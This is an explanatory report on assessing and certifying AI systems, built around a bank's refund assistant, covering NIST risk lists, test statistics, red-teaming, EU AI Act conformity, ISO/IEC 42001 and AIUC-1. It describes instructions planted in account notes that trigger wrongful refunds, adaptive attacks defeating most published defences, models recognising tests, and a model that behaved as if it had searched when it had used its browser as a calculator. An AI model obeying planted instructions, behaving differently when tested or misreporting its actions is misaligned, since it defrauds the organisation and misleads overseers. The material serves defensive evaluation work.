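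Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but objects to the remedies. It argues that the Berkeley profile still builds on the model-centred approach that the profile itself criticises, and that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". A control that relies on an agent's cooperation is not much use if the agent may undermine oversight.

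How far this objection applies depends on whether the assistant can ignore or change the control. The bank's refund counter is a separate program that the assistant has no permission to change, so it would stop the assistant even if the assistant disobeyed its instructions. An instruction to "ask a colleague before paying more than 200 euros" would not, because the assistant could ignore it. The counter would also lose its protective value if somebody later gave the assistant access to its settings to save the staff some work. The bank should therefore record whether the assistant can alter each control in the register.

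NIST has spread its work on agents over several projects, and much of it is unfinished. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes as a programme on interoperability, identity and security. Identity matters because an organisation needs to know which agent did something and on whose authority. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is part of a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use* offers legal advice to companies and recommends that they examine closely how they define and supervise an agent's authority and whether they can trace its actions. At the bank, the payment log should at least distinguish refunds by the assistant from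 refunds by staff.

NIST plans security "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases, including a language-model assistant, a single agent and a group of agents. In October 2026 the project had an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no overlay for agents yet. The cybersecurity profile for AI that Megas and colleagues drafted in 2025 isn't final either, and NCCoE is still reviewing the comments on it.

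*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of attacks, has been revised more often than NIST's generative AI profile. Earlier editions are dated 2023 and 2025, and comments on the latest draft, dated 9 November, are due by 18 December. The profile is still in its July 2024 version. The taxonomy sorts attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the new draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for them. The bank's testers could use the taxonomy to expand row 1 into several kinds of attack, but it would not help them with the split refund, which involves no attacker.

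NIST, NSA and CISA have published version 1.0 of joint guidance that covers such cases. Its ten voluntary practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutdown and notifying the government. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, but say they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. After a control incident, the bank would therefore test the repaired limit before turning the refund tool back on.

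### The case for a fixed list

Despite these gaps, the NIST list is worth keeping and adding to. The profile included the bank's most expensive risk, the planted instruction, in July 2024. A small credit union with no security specialist could have found it there and kept its assistant from reading free-text notes before making a payment.

Even a heading that looks irrelevant can be useful. A bank might skip "dangerous, violent or hateful content", under which NIST mentions studies where people disclosed mental health problems to chatbots and reacted badly to unhelpful answers. Customers in debt may well do the same, and a team of payment specialists might not have thought of this. A common list thus sets a minimum for organisations that would otherwise do less.

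It also makes comparison easier. If the bank sends the same 12 headings to three vendors and one returns nothing under "value chain", the omission is obvious. Three essays on responsible AI would be much harder to compare. The OCC framework for bank examiners has 16 components, and a summary table pairs them with illustrative AI risks, so examiners at different banks can work through the same headings. Stable identifiers also help when relating one catalogue of controls to another. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the NIST profile to another catalogue, so a company that already uses that catalogue doesn't have to start again.

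However, a voluntary minimum won't do much for the weakest organisations. Members of the Berkeley team make this point in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, where they call for mandatory standards for developers of general-purpose models and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. Mandatory standards also have a drawback, because a company that is inspected against 12 risk headings has less reason to look for risks outside them.

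NIST's MS-3.2-001 offers a partial remedy, a process for identifying emergent risks that includes consulting people outside the organisation. The bank could make this a standing item at its monthly risk meeting and let attendees add new risks to the register. Updating the common list annually, as Berkeley does, would pass these discoveries on to organisations that hold no such meetings. It would also make vendors slightly harder to compare, because a bank would have to check which year's list each had answered.

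## Testing before release and what a clean result supports

Before launch, the bank needs numbers for several rows of its risk register, such as how often the assistant misstates a fee. Testers can get these numbers by scoring the system's answers to a fixed set of prompts (benchmarking), trying to make it fail (red-teaming), or having ordinary people use it under realistic conditions (a field trial). NIST (2025) used all three methods in the pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which covered seven applications from five organisations.

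### Benchmarks, red-teaming and field trials

A benchmark is easy to repeat and uses the same questions for every model, so it suits a bank that is comparing vendors or checking whether a model can do what its maker claims. But the score depends on the question format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The score also depends on how many times testers ask each question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) put the same prompts to a model many times, and about 5.5% of the responses were failures even with the randomness setting at zero. A tester who asks each question only once can easily miss such failures.

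Red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the system. If the assistant refuses a blunt request for money, they can try a sad story, another language or a planted note. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, warns that risks may still be high when a red team finds none. The result can depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

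A field trial shows what people encounter when they use a system, and how often. NIST adds that it also shows "for whom" the system is helpful or harmful. At the bank, a month-long trial with 500 volunteers might reveal that customers writing in a second language give up halfway through a complaint. Such a trial is too small to catch rare failures, and it rarely tests the system against theft because volunteers seldom attempt it.

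The three methods can give very different scores to the same application. NIST scored the pilot applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in the field trial. An assistant that was supposed to discuss television series without spoiling the plot scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 on the same three tests. Chance may explain some of these differences, because the fixed sets had only eight prompts for the meal planner and three for the television assistant. Still, a team that had run only the fixed prompts would have seen the meal planner's highest risk score and the television assistant's lowest.

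### What 3,000 clean conversations allow

Suppose the bank tests 3,000 ordinary conversations and finds no mistaken refunds. Let *p* be the true share of conversations that end in one. If the conversations are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

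With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 100,000 conversations a month, that could still mean up to 100 mistaken refunds, worth 20,000 euros. The board tolerates 5,000 euros in ordinary traffic, or 25 mistaken refunds, so the bank would need 12,000 clean conversations to show it is within that limit.

The bound means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a test of this size would come out clean less than one time in twenty. It is not a forecast of 100 failures, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. But the bank's system does have a fault, which affects about one conversation in 10,000, and a test of 3,000 would miss it 74% of the time. The bank's larger test found two mistaken refunds in 20,000 conversations, a rate equivalent to only ten a month. For two failures, though, the bound is about 6.3/*n*, or 31 mistaken refunds a month, so even that test doesn't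 quite establish that losses will stay within the board's limit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 statistical paper. Kaur, who works at a security company, defends clean results against critics who consider safety benchmarks almost worthless. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, it would answer 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many clean trials. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested proposal for linking test results to release decisions, gives the number needed as 29 for a bound below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

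Clean results are also weak evidence of whether a new version is better than the old one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, so developers cannot tell whether extra training made failures rarer. It proposes making the failure artificially more common, measuring the raised rate, and using that to estimate the normal rate. Without such a technique, by Kaur's calculation, developers need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

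Independence is the assumption testers break most easily. Suppose the bank's 3,000 conversations are 120 templates with 25 variations each. If the assistant handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the next one too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. The bound then rises to roughly 0.34%, or 340 mistaken refunds a month. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but similar prompts certainly make a clean result less informative.

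The bank also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents in use by multiplying a model's failure probability by the expected number of queries. It uses three definitions of failure, the narrowest covering only harmful answers and the broadest also including gibberish. A bank that counts only refunds to the wrong person will report a lower failure rate than one that also counts refunds of the wrong amount.

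### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The 3/*n* bound applies to conversations drawn in the same way as the test conversations. Kaur shows that without an assumption connecting the test inputs to the real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on failures in use, because all the failures may lie in a small region of inputs that testers almost never sample. Attackers who find such a region, like the one who discovered the 200-euro phrase, can keep sending inputs from it.

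Attackers can also try repeatedly. Suppose an attacker has no special knowledge, and each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate that the 3,000 clean conversations couldn't rule out. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ. This is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000, the number the testers made.

The bank could lock an account after ten refused refund requests, which would reduce the chance of success to about 1% per account. But an attacker with 100 accounts could still make 1,000 attempts.

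Real attackers do better than this, because they learn from refusals and keep the progress they have made. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much that matters in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They consider an AI agent attempting a dangerous task with several steps, but the arithmetic also applies to a thief who has to get past several obstacles. Suppose the task has *k* steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with a small probability *p*, and the agent gets *B* such attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is about *Bp*ᵏ. If it keeps every step it has passed, the chance is about (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!. With four steps, 100 attempts and a success rate of 0.1% per step, keeping progress makes the agent tens of thousands of times more likely to finish.

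The same clean test can therefore support very different claims. In their example, testers try each of four steps ten times and never succeed. If failures erase all progress, this result supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If progress survives, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the steps are no easier in use than in the test, which the test can't check. At the bank, progress survives because a false instruction planted in an account note is still there after the assistant has ignored it once.

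### What a red team's effort can support

Since red-teamers also learn from refusals, the bank can't put their attempts into the 3/*n* formula. Kaur gives the example of an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last. Together, those attempts count as one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different tester and no shared notes.

Red-teaming can support a statement about effort instead. Suppose the developers block the six tricks found earlier, and the bank then hires two specialists in prompt injection. They have a customer's login and permission to edit account notes, but can't see the assistant's instructions. After 80 hours they haven't obtained a refund. The bank can then state that two people with this skill and access failed to break this version in 80 hours. The result doesn't show that the assistant is secure, or that a third specialist would need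 more than 80 hours. Srivastava likewise limits results on misuse to the effort and version tested, because attackers respond to the system and its controls. Attackers' methods also improve after the test.

The statement means more if readers know how good the team is. Kaur recommends testing the team on a positive control, a reference model with a known weakness. If a team that breaks 90% of seriously weak assistants and 10% of acceptable ones fails against the bank's assistant, the odds that the assistant is seriously weak fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable assistants, perhaps because it counts every clumsy answer as a success, the odds fall by only a third. So a high success rate is weak evidence of a red team's skill unless there is also evidence that the team rarely breaks acceptable assistants. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration,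 and the rate for acceptable assistants is hard to measure because somebody first has to establish that an assistant is acceptable.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a system's test results before release and its behaviour afterwards. They say it arises because many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, scores don't reliably predict behaviour in real use, and no test can anticipate every way of failing. In one study they cite, developers tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A bank that tunes its assistant to be agreeable could have the same problem and see no sign of it in the scores.

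OpenAI has tested how far better sampling can close the gap. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real traffic after release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance.

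Predicting the rates themselves was harder. One model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. For that release, assuming every rate would match the previous model's was at least as accurate on average as the simulation. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. The bank could replay its old conversations in the same way, but it would have to simulate the refund tool so that the test didn't pay out real money.

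A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to trigger such a failure, then extrapolates from the queries most likely to do so to predict what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. The forecast doesn't cover changes in the kind of query, so it can help with growth in ordinary traffic but not with a new attack.

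A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internals in which researchers found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

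A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and some tests are realistic enough to pass for real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at telling the UK AI Security Institute's simulated coding tasks from real ones. But two of them, when prompted, could distinguish the institute's research-sabotage tests from ordinary use. Realism matters most in tests for deliberate misconduct, and it may also be hardest to achieve there.

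Testing before release is still useful. Before any customer had used the assistant, the bank's own tests found a payment fault and six tricks that worked on it. But the results need enough detail for a reader to judge how far they apply.

### What a release report should state

Developers often omit the exact number of failures or tests. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave both numbers for a yes-or-no measure of harm. Even when both are given, they can be ambiguous. The document for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported a problem with four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, but a reader can calculate only the share of prompts that caused a problem, not the share of responses that had one.

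Srivastava recommends recording the whole configuration with each result, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources and controls. A short report for the bank, with invented entries, might look like this.

| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Vendor's model of 14 May; the bank's instructions, version 12 for the first two tests and version 13 for the third |
| Configuration | Reads account notes; randomness setting as in live use; separate program stops automatic refunds at 60 a day |
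| Tools and permissions | Can pay up to 200 euros at a time; can't change its own limits |
| Definition of failure | Any refund to someone who isn't owed it |
| Ordinary conversations | 20,000, sampled from last year's customer chats; 2 failures; 95% upper bound of 31 per 100,000 |
| First red team | The bank's own testers; 300 attempts; 6 successes, all through planted notes |
| Second red team | Two outside specialists; 80 hours; customer login and permission to edit notes; no successes |
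| Not tested | Languages other than the bank's main two; automated attacks with thousands of attempts; any later model from the vendor |

The 20,000 ordinary conversations tested version 12 of the assistant, but customers will use version 13, because the developers changed the assistant's instructions to block the six tricks. A summary without version numbers would have hidden this difference. A new instruction that makes the assistant suspicious of account notes might also make it refuse honest claims. The bank can repeat the ordinary test before launch, or release version 13 and record that nobody has measured its error rate.

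If the bank later adds a third language, the people running the assistant can see from the last row that the test results don't apply to it.

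## Getting a system or an organisation certified

The release report is the bank's account of its own tests. A customer, a regulator or an insurer may want an outsider's judgement, or at least a signed statement with legal consequences. The EU's AI Act requires such a statement for systems it classes as high-risk. The bank could also choose to be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage AI, or AIUC-1, which covers AI agents and was written by a company that also arranges insurance for them.

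### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Annex I covers AI that affects the safety of products regulated by the laws it lists, such as those on medical devices and toys. Annex III covers eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

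The refund assistant is in neither group. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common types of agent by what they do, and counts a customer-service agent that pays refunds as high-risk only if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions. The refund assistant still has to comply with data protection law and the Act's transparency rules.

If the bank wanted its assistant to judge whether a customer is creditworthy enough for an overdraft, that would be an Annex III use. The bank would be the "provider", the party with most of the duties, because it puts the system into service under its own name. The vendor has separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model.

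The bank has about a year to prepare. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for Annex I systems now start on 2 August 2028. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

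A system already in use on the starting date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the bank launches its overdraft assistant in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it needs no conformity assessment, but it would need one if it launched the same assistant a month later. This encourages the bank to launch early and then put off improvements, since a major redesign for better security could require a full assessment.

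### How the bank would assess its own system

The work begins with risk management. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, describes this as a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks, estimates how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, adds any that emerge in operation, and takes measures against them. Before release, the provider has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

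These requirements resemble the NIST framework, except that they are compulsory. The Act also leaves the provider to set the threshold for acceptable risk. It requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure.

The duty covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This clearly includes the risk that the assistant wrongly turns down a customer because of her nationality. The risk that a thief could take 12,000 euros a day from the bank would not count on its own, so the bank can't just submit its existing risk register. Article 15, on cybersecurity, covers resistance to attack separately.

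The bank then has to show that the system meets the requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, all except biometrics, use "internal control", in which no outside body takes part. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* lists the three checks involved:

1. The bank verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and documenting AI, complies with the Act.
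2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the assistant meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the assistant, and the way it will monitor it, match the documentation.

If all three checks succeed, the bank signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under the European Commission's *Article 47*, the bank, as the provider, assumes responsibility for compliance by signing. It has to keep the declaration, which has no expiry date, available to the authorities for ten years and update it "as appropriate".

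The bank also adds the CE marking, which is also found on toys and kettles, in digital form if the system is digital. If an outside assessor was involved, its identification number follows the letters, according to the European Commission's *Article 48*. A customer who sees a CE marking without a number can therefore conclude that the provider did the assessment itself.

### When an outside body decides

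A "notified body" is an assessment organisation designated by a member state. Providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have fully applied the relevant European standards, or common specifications adopted in their place. Otherwise they must use a notified body. AI in products follows the procedure in the law covering that product, which often also involves a notified body.

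The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure. A company that sells face recognition to airports, for example, would apply to a notified body with its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. It would also declare in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

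The assessors then examine the quality management system and the documentation. Where relevant, they get full access to the data used for training and testing. They can demand more evidence or more tests, and if the company's own tests don't satisfy them, they must run adequate tests themselves. They can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed.

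So the assessors mostly work from documents and do their own testing only as a fallback. The name of the certificate they issue, the "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", reflects this. If the system doesn't conform, they have to refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem lies in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before it can apply again.

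The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to four years for an Annex III system and five years for an Annex I system. The notified body can extend it repeatedly, by up to the same length each time, after a new assessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it suspends, withdraws or restricts the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal. Between assessments, the body carries out "periodic audits" of the quality management system and may test the AI system again, but the Act sets no interval for either.

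### What continues after the gate

Under both procedures, a system is assessed once and reassessed only if it is substantially modified. The Act combines this with continuing duties for providers. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. Providers also have to report serious incidents.

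The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor sees it before release. Data collected after release feed back into the risk management process. If the overdraft assistant turned down twice as many students in spring as in autumn, the bank would have to ask whether this was a new risk, even though nobody had changed the assistant.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes the Act as a lifecycle regime, in which the first assessment sets a baseline and monitoring tracks compliance with it. That is a fair reading, and critics who treat the Act as a one-time certificate leave out the monitoring. However, the monitoring duty is less defined than the first assessment, which has specified checks and a signature, because it has no set frequency or thresholds. ETSI TS 104 008, a European technical specification, is one attempt to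 make the duty more exact. The 2026 amendments dropped the plan for a binding monitoring template to give providers more flexibility. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template, three months before the duties start for the bank.

### Standards and assessors are late

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and "harmonised standards" are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it has met the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

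The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, presents it as part of a broader suite. The two organisations had already tried to speed up the rest. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the key standards available by the end of 2026.

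The cybersecurity standard will miss that target. According to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, the draft went out for public comment in May 2026 and is forecast to be published on 12 January 2027. This standard matters most against attackers, and it illustrates how slowly a fixed text catches up with their methods. Nannini and colleagues found that major surveys of attacks on AI agents had appeared too late for the working drafts of early 2026. Public comments may have led to their inclusion since.

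The delay affects providers differently. The bank can assess itself without any harmonised standard, but it has to work out from the law what "appropriate" means. A biometrics company loses its right to assess itself and has to find a notified body.

Assessment bodies may be scarce. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements as one reason for the postponement. In the meantime, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if their competence has been checked. They have until late January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Each designation covers particular types of system. "Agentic AI" has no code of its own and falls under the code for "other emerging AI technologies", so a body's experience with face recognition would be little evidence that it can judge an agent.

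### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system. This means its policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews for AI, not a piece of software. The organisation chooses which of its activities to include, so a bank's certificate might cover customer service but not lending.

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. The first audit has two stages. Auditors read the documents to see whether the bank is ready, and then they visit, interview staff and check whether people do what the documents prescribe. A certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certification body can suspend the certificate if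 the management system persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or if the bank doesn't allow the audits.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. The bank has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, and its certifier has to meet ISO/IEC 42006. Neither standard gives the bank a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. EN 18286 is the European standard written for that purpose.

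A certificate of this kind doesn't mean that the overdraft assistant is safe. *CEDAR-42001* breaks the standard's requirements down into 159 audit questions on matters such as leadership, planning, operation and performance evaluation. The bank could answer the questions on risk with its register, its test reports and the minutes of its monthly meeting. The auditors could then rightly find that the bank conforms, without having typed a false instruction into an account note themselves.

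Audit results that show conformity can also differ widely in quality. The same paper applies its method to an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Of the company's audit results, 89.9% showed conformity, but only 34.3% of those reached the level that the method counts as high assurance. With other cutoffs for high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the company and its evidence are synthetic, the example illustrates how a company can do well in an audit despite mediocre practice, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

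An accident in October 2023 illustrates the limits of such audits. Another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. It had failed to keep tracking her position, its control software chose an unsafe response, and remote staff couldn't intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how the company had communicated and reported the accident. A management audit might have picked up weak incident reporting, but somebody would have had to test the car in that situation to find the dangerous manoeuvre.

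Industrial security has long used separate standards for organisations and systems, with ISO/IEC 27001 covering the management of information security and the IEC 62443 series covering the technical systems. An AI company that holds only the management certificate has certified its organisation but not its system. That certification is still useful, because testing the assistant cannot show whether the bank will test it again when the marketing department next raises a limit.

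### AIUC-1 certifies an agent

AIUC-1 is closer to what the refund assistant needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the standard in 2025 for AI agents that businesses sell or use. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An auditor reviews the applicant's policies and technical controls, and outside testers try to make the agent give harmful answers, invent facts or misuse its tools.

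The certificate lasts 12 months. The standard, as published in 2025, calls for third-party technical testing at least every three months, and the company also revises the requirements quarterly. New attacks can therefore be added to the tests within months, whereas a European standard takes years.

At 100,000 conversations a month, the bank's assistant would hold about 300,000 conversations between quarterly tests and 1.2 million between annual ISO audits, which wouldn't include testing it. A system with the same traffic would hold 4.8 million over the four-year life of an Annex III certificate.

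As with any red team, the bank should ask how many hours the testers spent and whether they could plant text in account notes.

When certification is linked to insurance, the insurer has a good reason to want hard tests because it has to pay for an agent's mistakes. But the company behind the standard also gains from more certificates and policies. No public comparison appears to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

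### The routes compared

| Route | Object | Assessor | Evidence | Validity | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management | The provider | Technical documentation, the provider's own tests, the monitoring plan | No expiry date; the provider keeps the declaration up to date | No certificate exists; authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market |
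| AI Act, notified body | The same | A designated outside body | The same, plus data access and further tests if needed | At most 4 years (Annex III) or 5 years (Annex I) | The system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Documents, interviews, records | 3 years, with surveillance audits at least once a year | Serious or persistent failure to meet the standard; refusal of audits |
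| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | An outside auditor and outside testers | Policies, technical controls, attacks on the agent | 12 months, with tests at least every 3 months | Failure to keep up the required testing |

### The case for certification

The best argument for certification is that someone other than the people who want to launch a system can block the launch. A notified body has no launch date to meet, and an airport's face recognition system can't lawfully go on the market without that body's certificate. Blocking a system before release is also cheaper for everyone than recalling it, because no customers depend on it yet.

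This power could matter a lot for agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, a conscientious assessor would have to refuse to certify such agents, however well they performed in a demonstration.

Independent testing has value even when a bank has its own testers, because an outsider, unlike them, doesn't know which faults their colleagues would find embarrassing. Common requirements, like a common list of risks, also make vendors easier to compare.

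Companies also benefit from legal certainty, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard knows in advance what will satisfy the authorities and can plan its budget and release date. Requirements that changed with every new attack would match the danger more closely, but a small company could never be sure that it had done enough. For systems that seldom change and few people have a motive to attack, a thorough review every few years may well be the better use of money.

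### What weakens it

These arguments apply fully only where an outsider does the assessing. For the overdraft assistant, as for AI that ranks job applicants or marks exams, the Act accepts the provider's own assessment. There is a practical case for this, because few notified bodies may be ready. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Until it does, most Annex III systems will carry a CE marking that no independent assessor has confirmed.

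The scope of a certificate is often narrower than buyers assume, and sometimes it is unclear. Ferrario imagines two border-control systems from the same vendor that use the same open-source models and passed the same tests, but differ in interface and speed. Officials want to treat them as one product, while the vendor, who charges much more for the faster one, insists that they are two. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test of its own for deciding this. The same uncertainty arises whenever a company uses evidence from one version of a system to support claims about another.

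A provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, and a certifier that refuses too often may lose customers. The Act is strictest about this for AI intended for the police, immigration and asylum authorities and EU institutions, where a public authority acts as the notified body if an outside assessment is needed. The 2026 amendments add a compromise for certain systems under the EU's AI Office, such as those whose provider also made the underlying model. The Commission appoints the notified body and can remove it, but the provider still pays. This is a sensible change because an assessor has less reason to please a provider that can't replace it.

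A certificate's age is harder to deal with. If the maker of a certified system replaced the underlying model every three months, a four-year certificate would span 16 models. The Act addresses this by requiring the provider to tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or a new assessment is necessary. But a newly discovered attack triggers no such notice, and the certificate stays valid unless the provider's monitoring, an audit or an incident reveals the weakness.

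## How quickly attackers overturn a test result

A new attack can leave a valid certificate out of date. Researchers have measured how long attackers take to find new attacks on AI safeguards and on ordinary software.

### Near-zero scores against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a safeguard on a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the safeguard and keep changing the attack until it works. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to retest 12 published defences. Some defended against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. For most of the 12, the original developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the retest, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

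| Type of defence | The idea | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (3 defences) | Extra text reminds the model of its real task or tells it to refuse | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | The model practises on examples of known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate program flags suspicious text | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks (2) | A secret test shows whether outside text has taken control of the model | Every case for one; 76% to 95% for the other, depending on what the attacker knew |

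In one paper, fixed attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time. In another paper only three months later, adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The first result was still correct for its set of attacks, and developers who reran that set every week would probably have kept getting about 2%. Frequent testing is little help against attackers unless the testers also look for new attacks.

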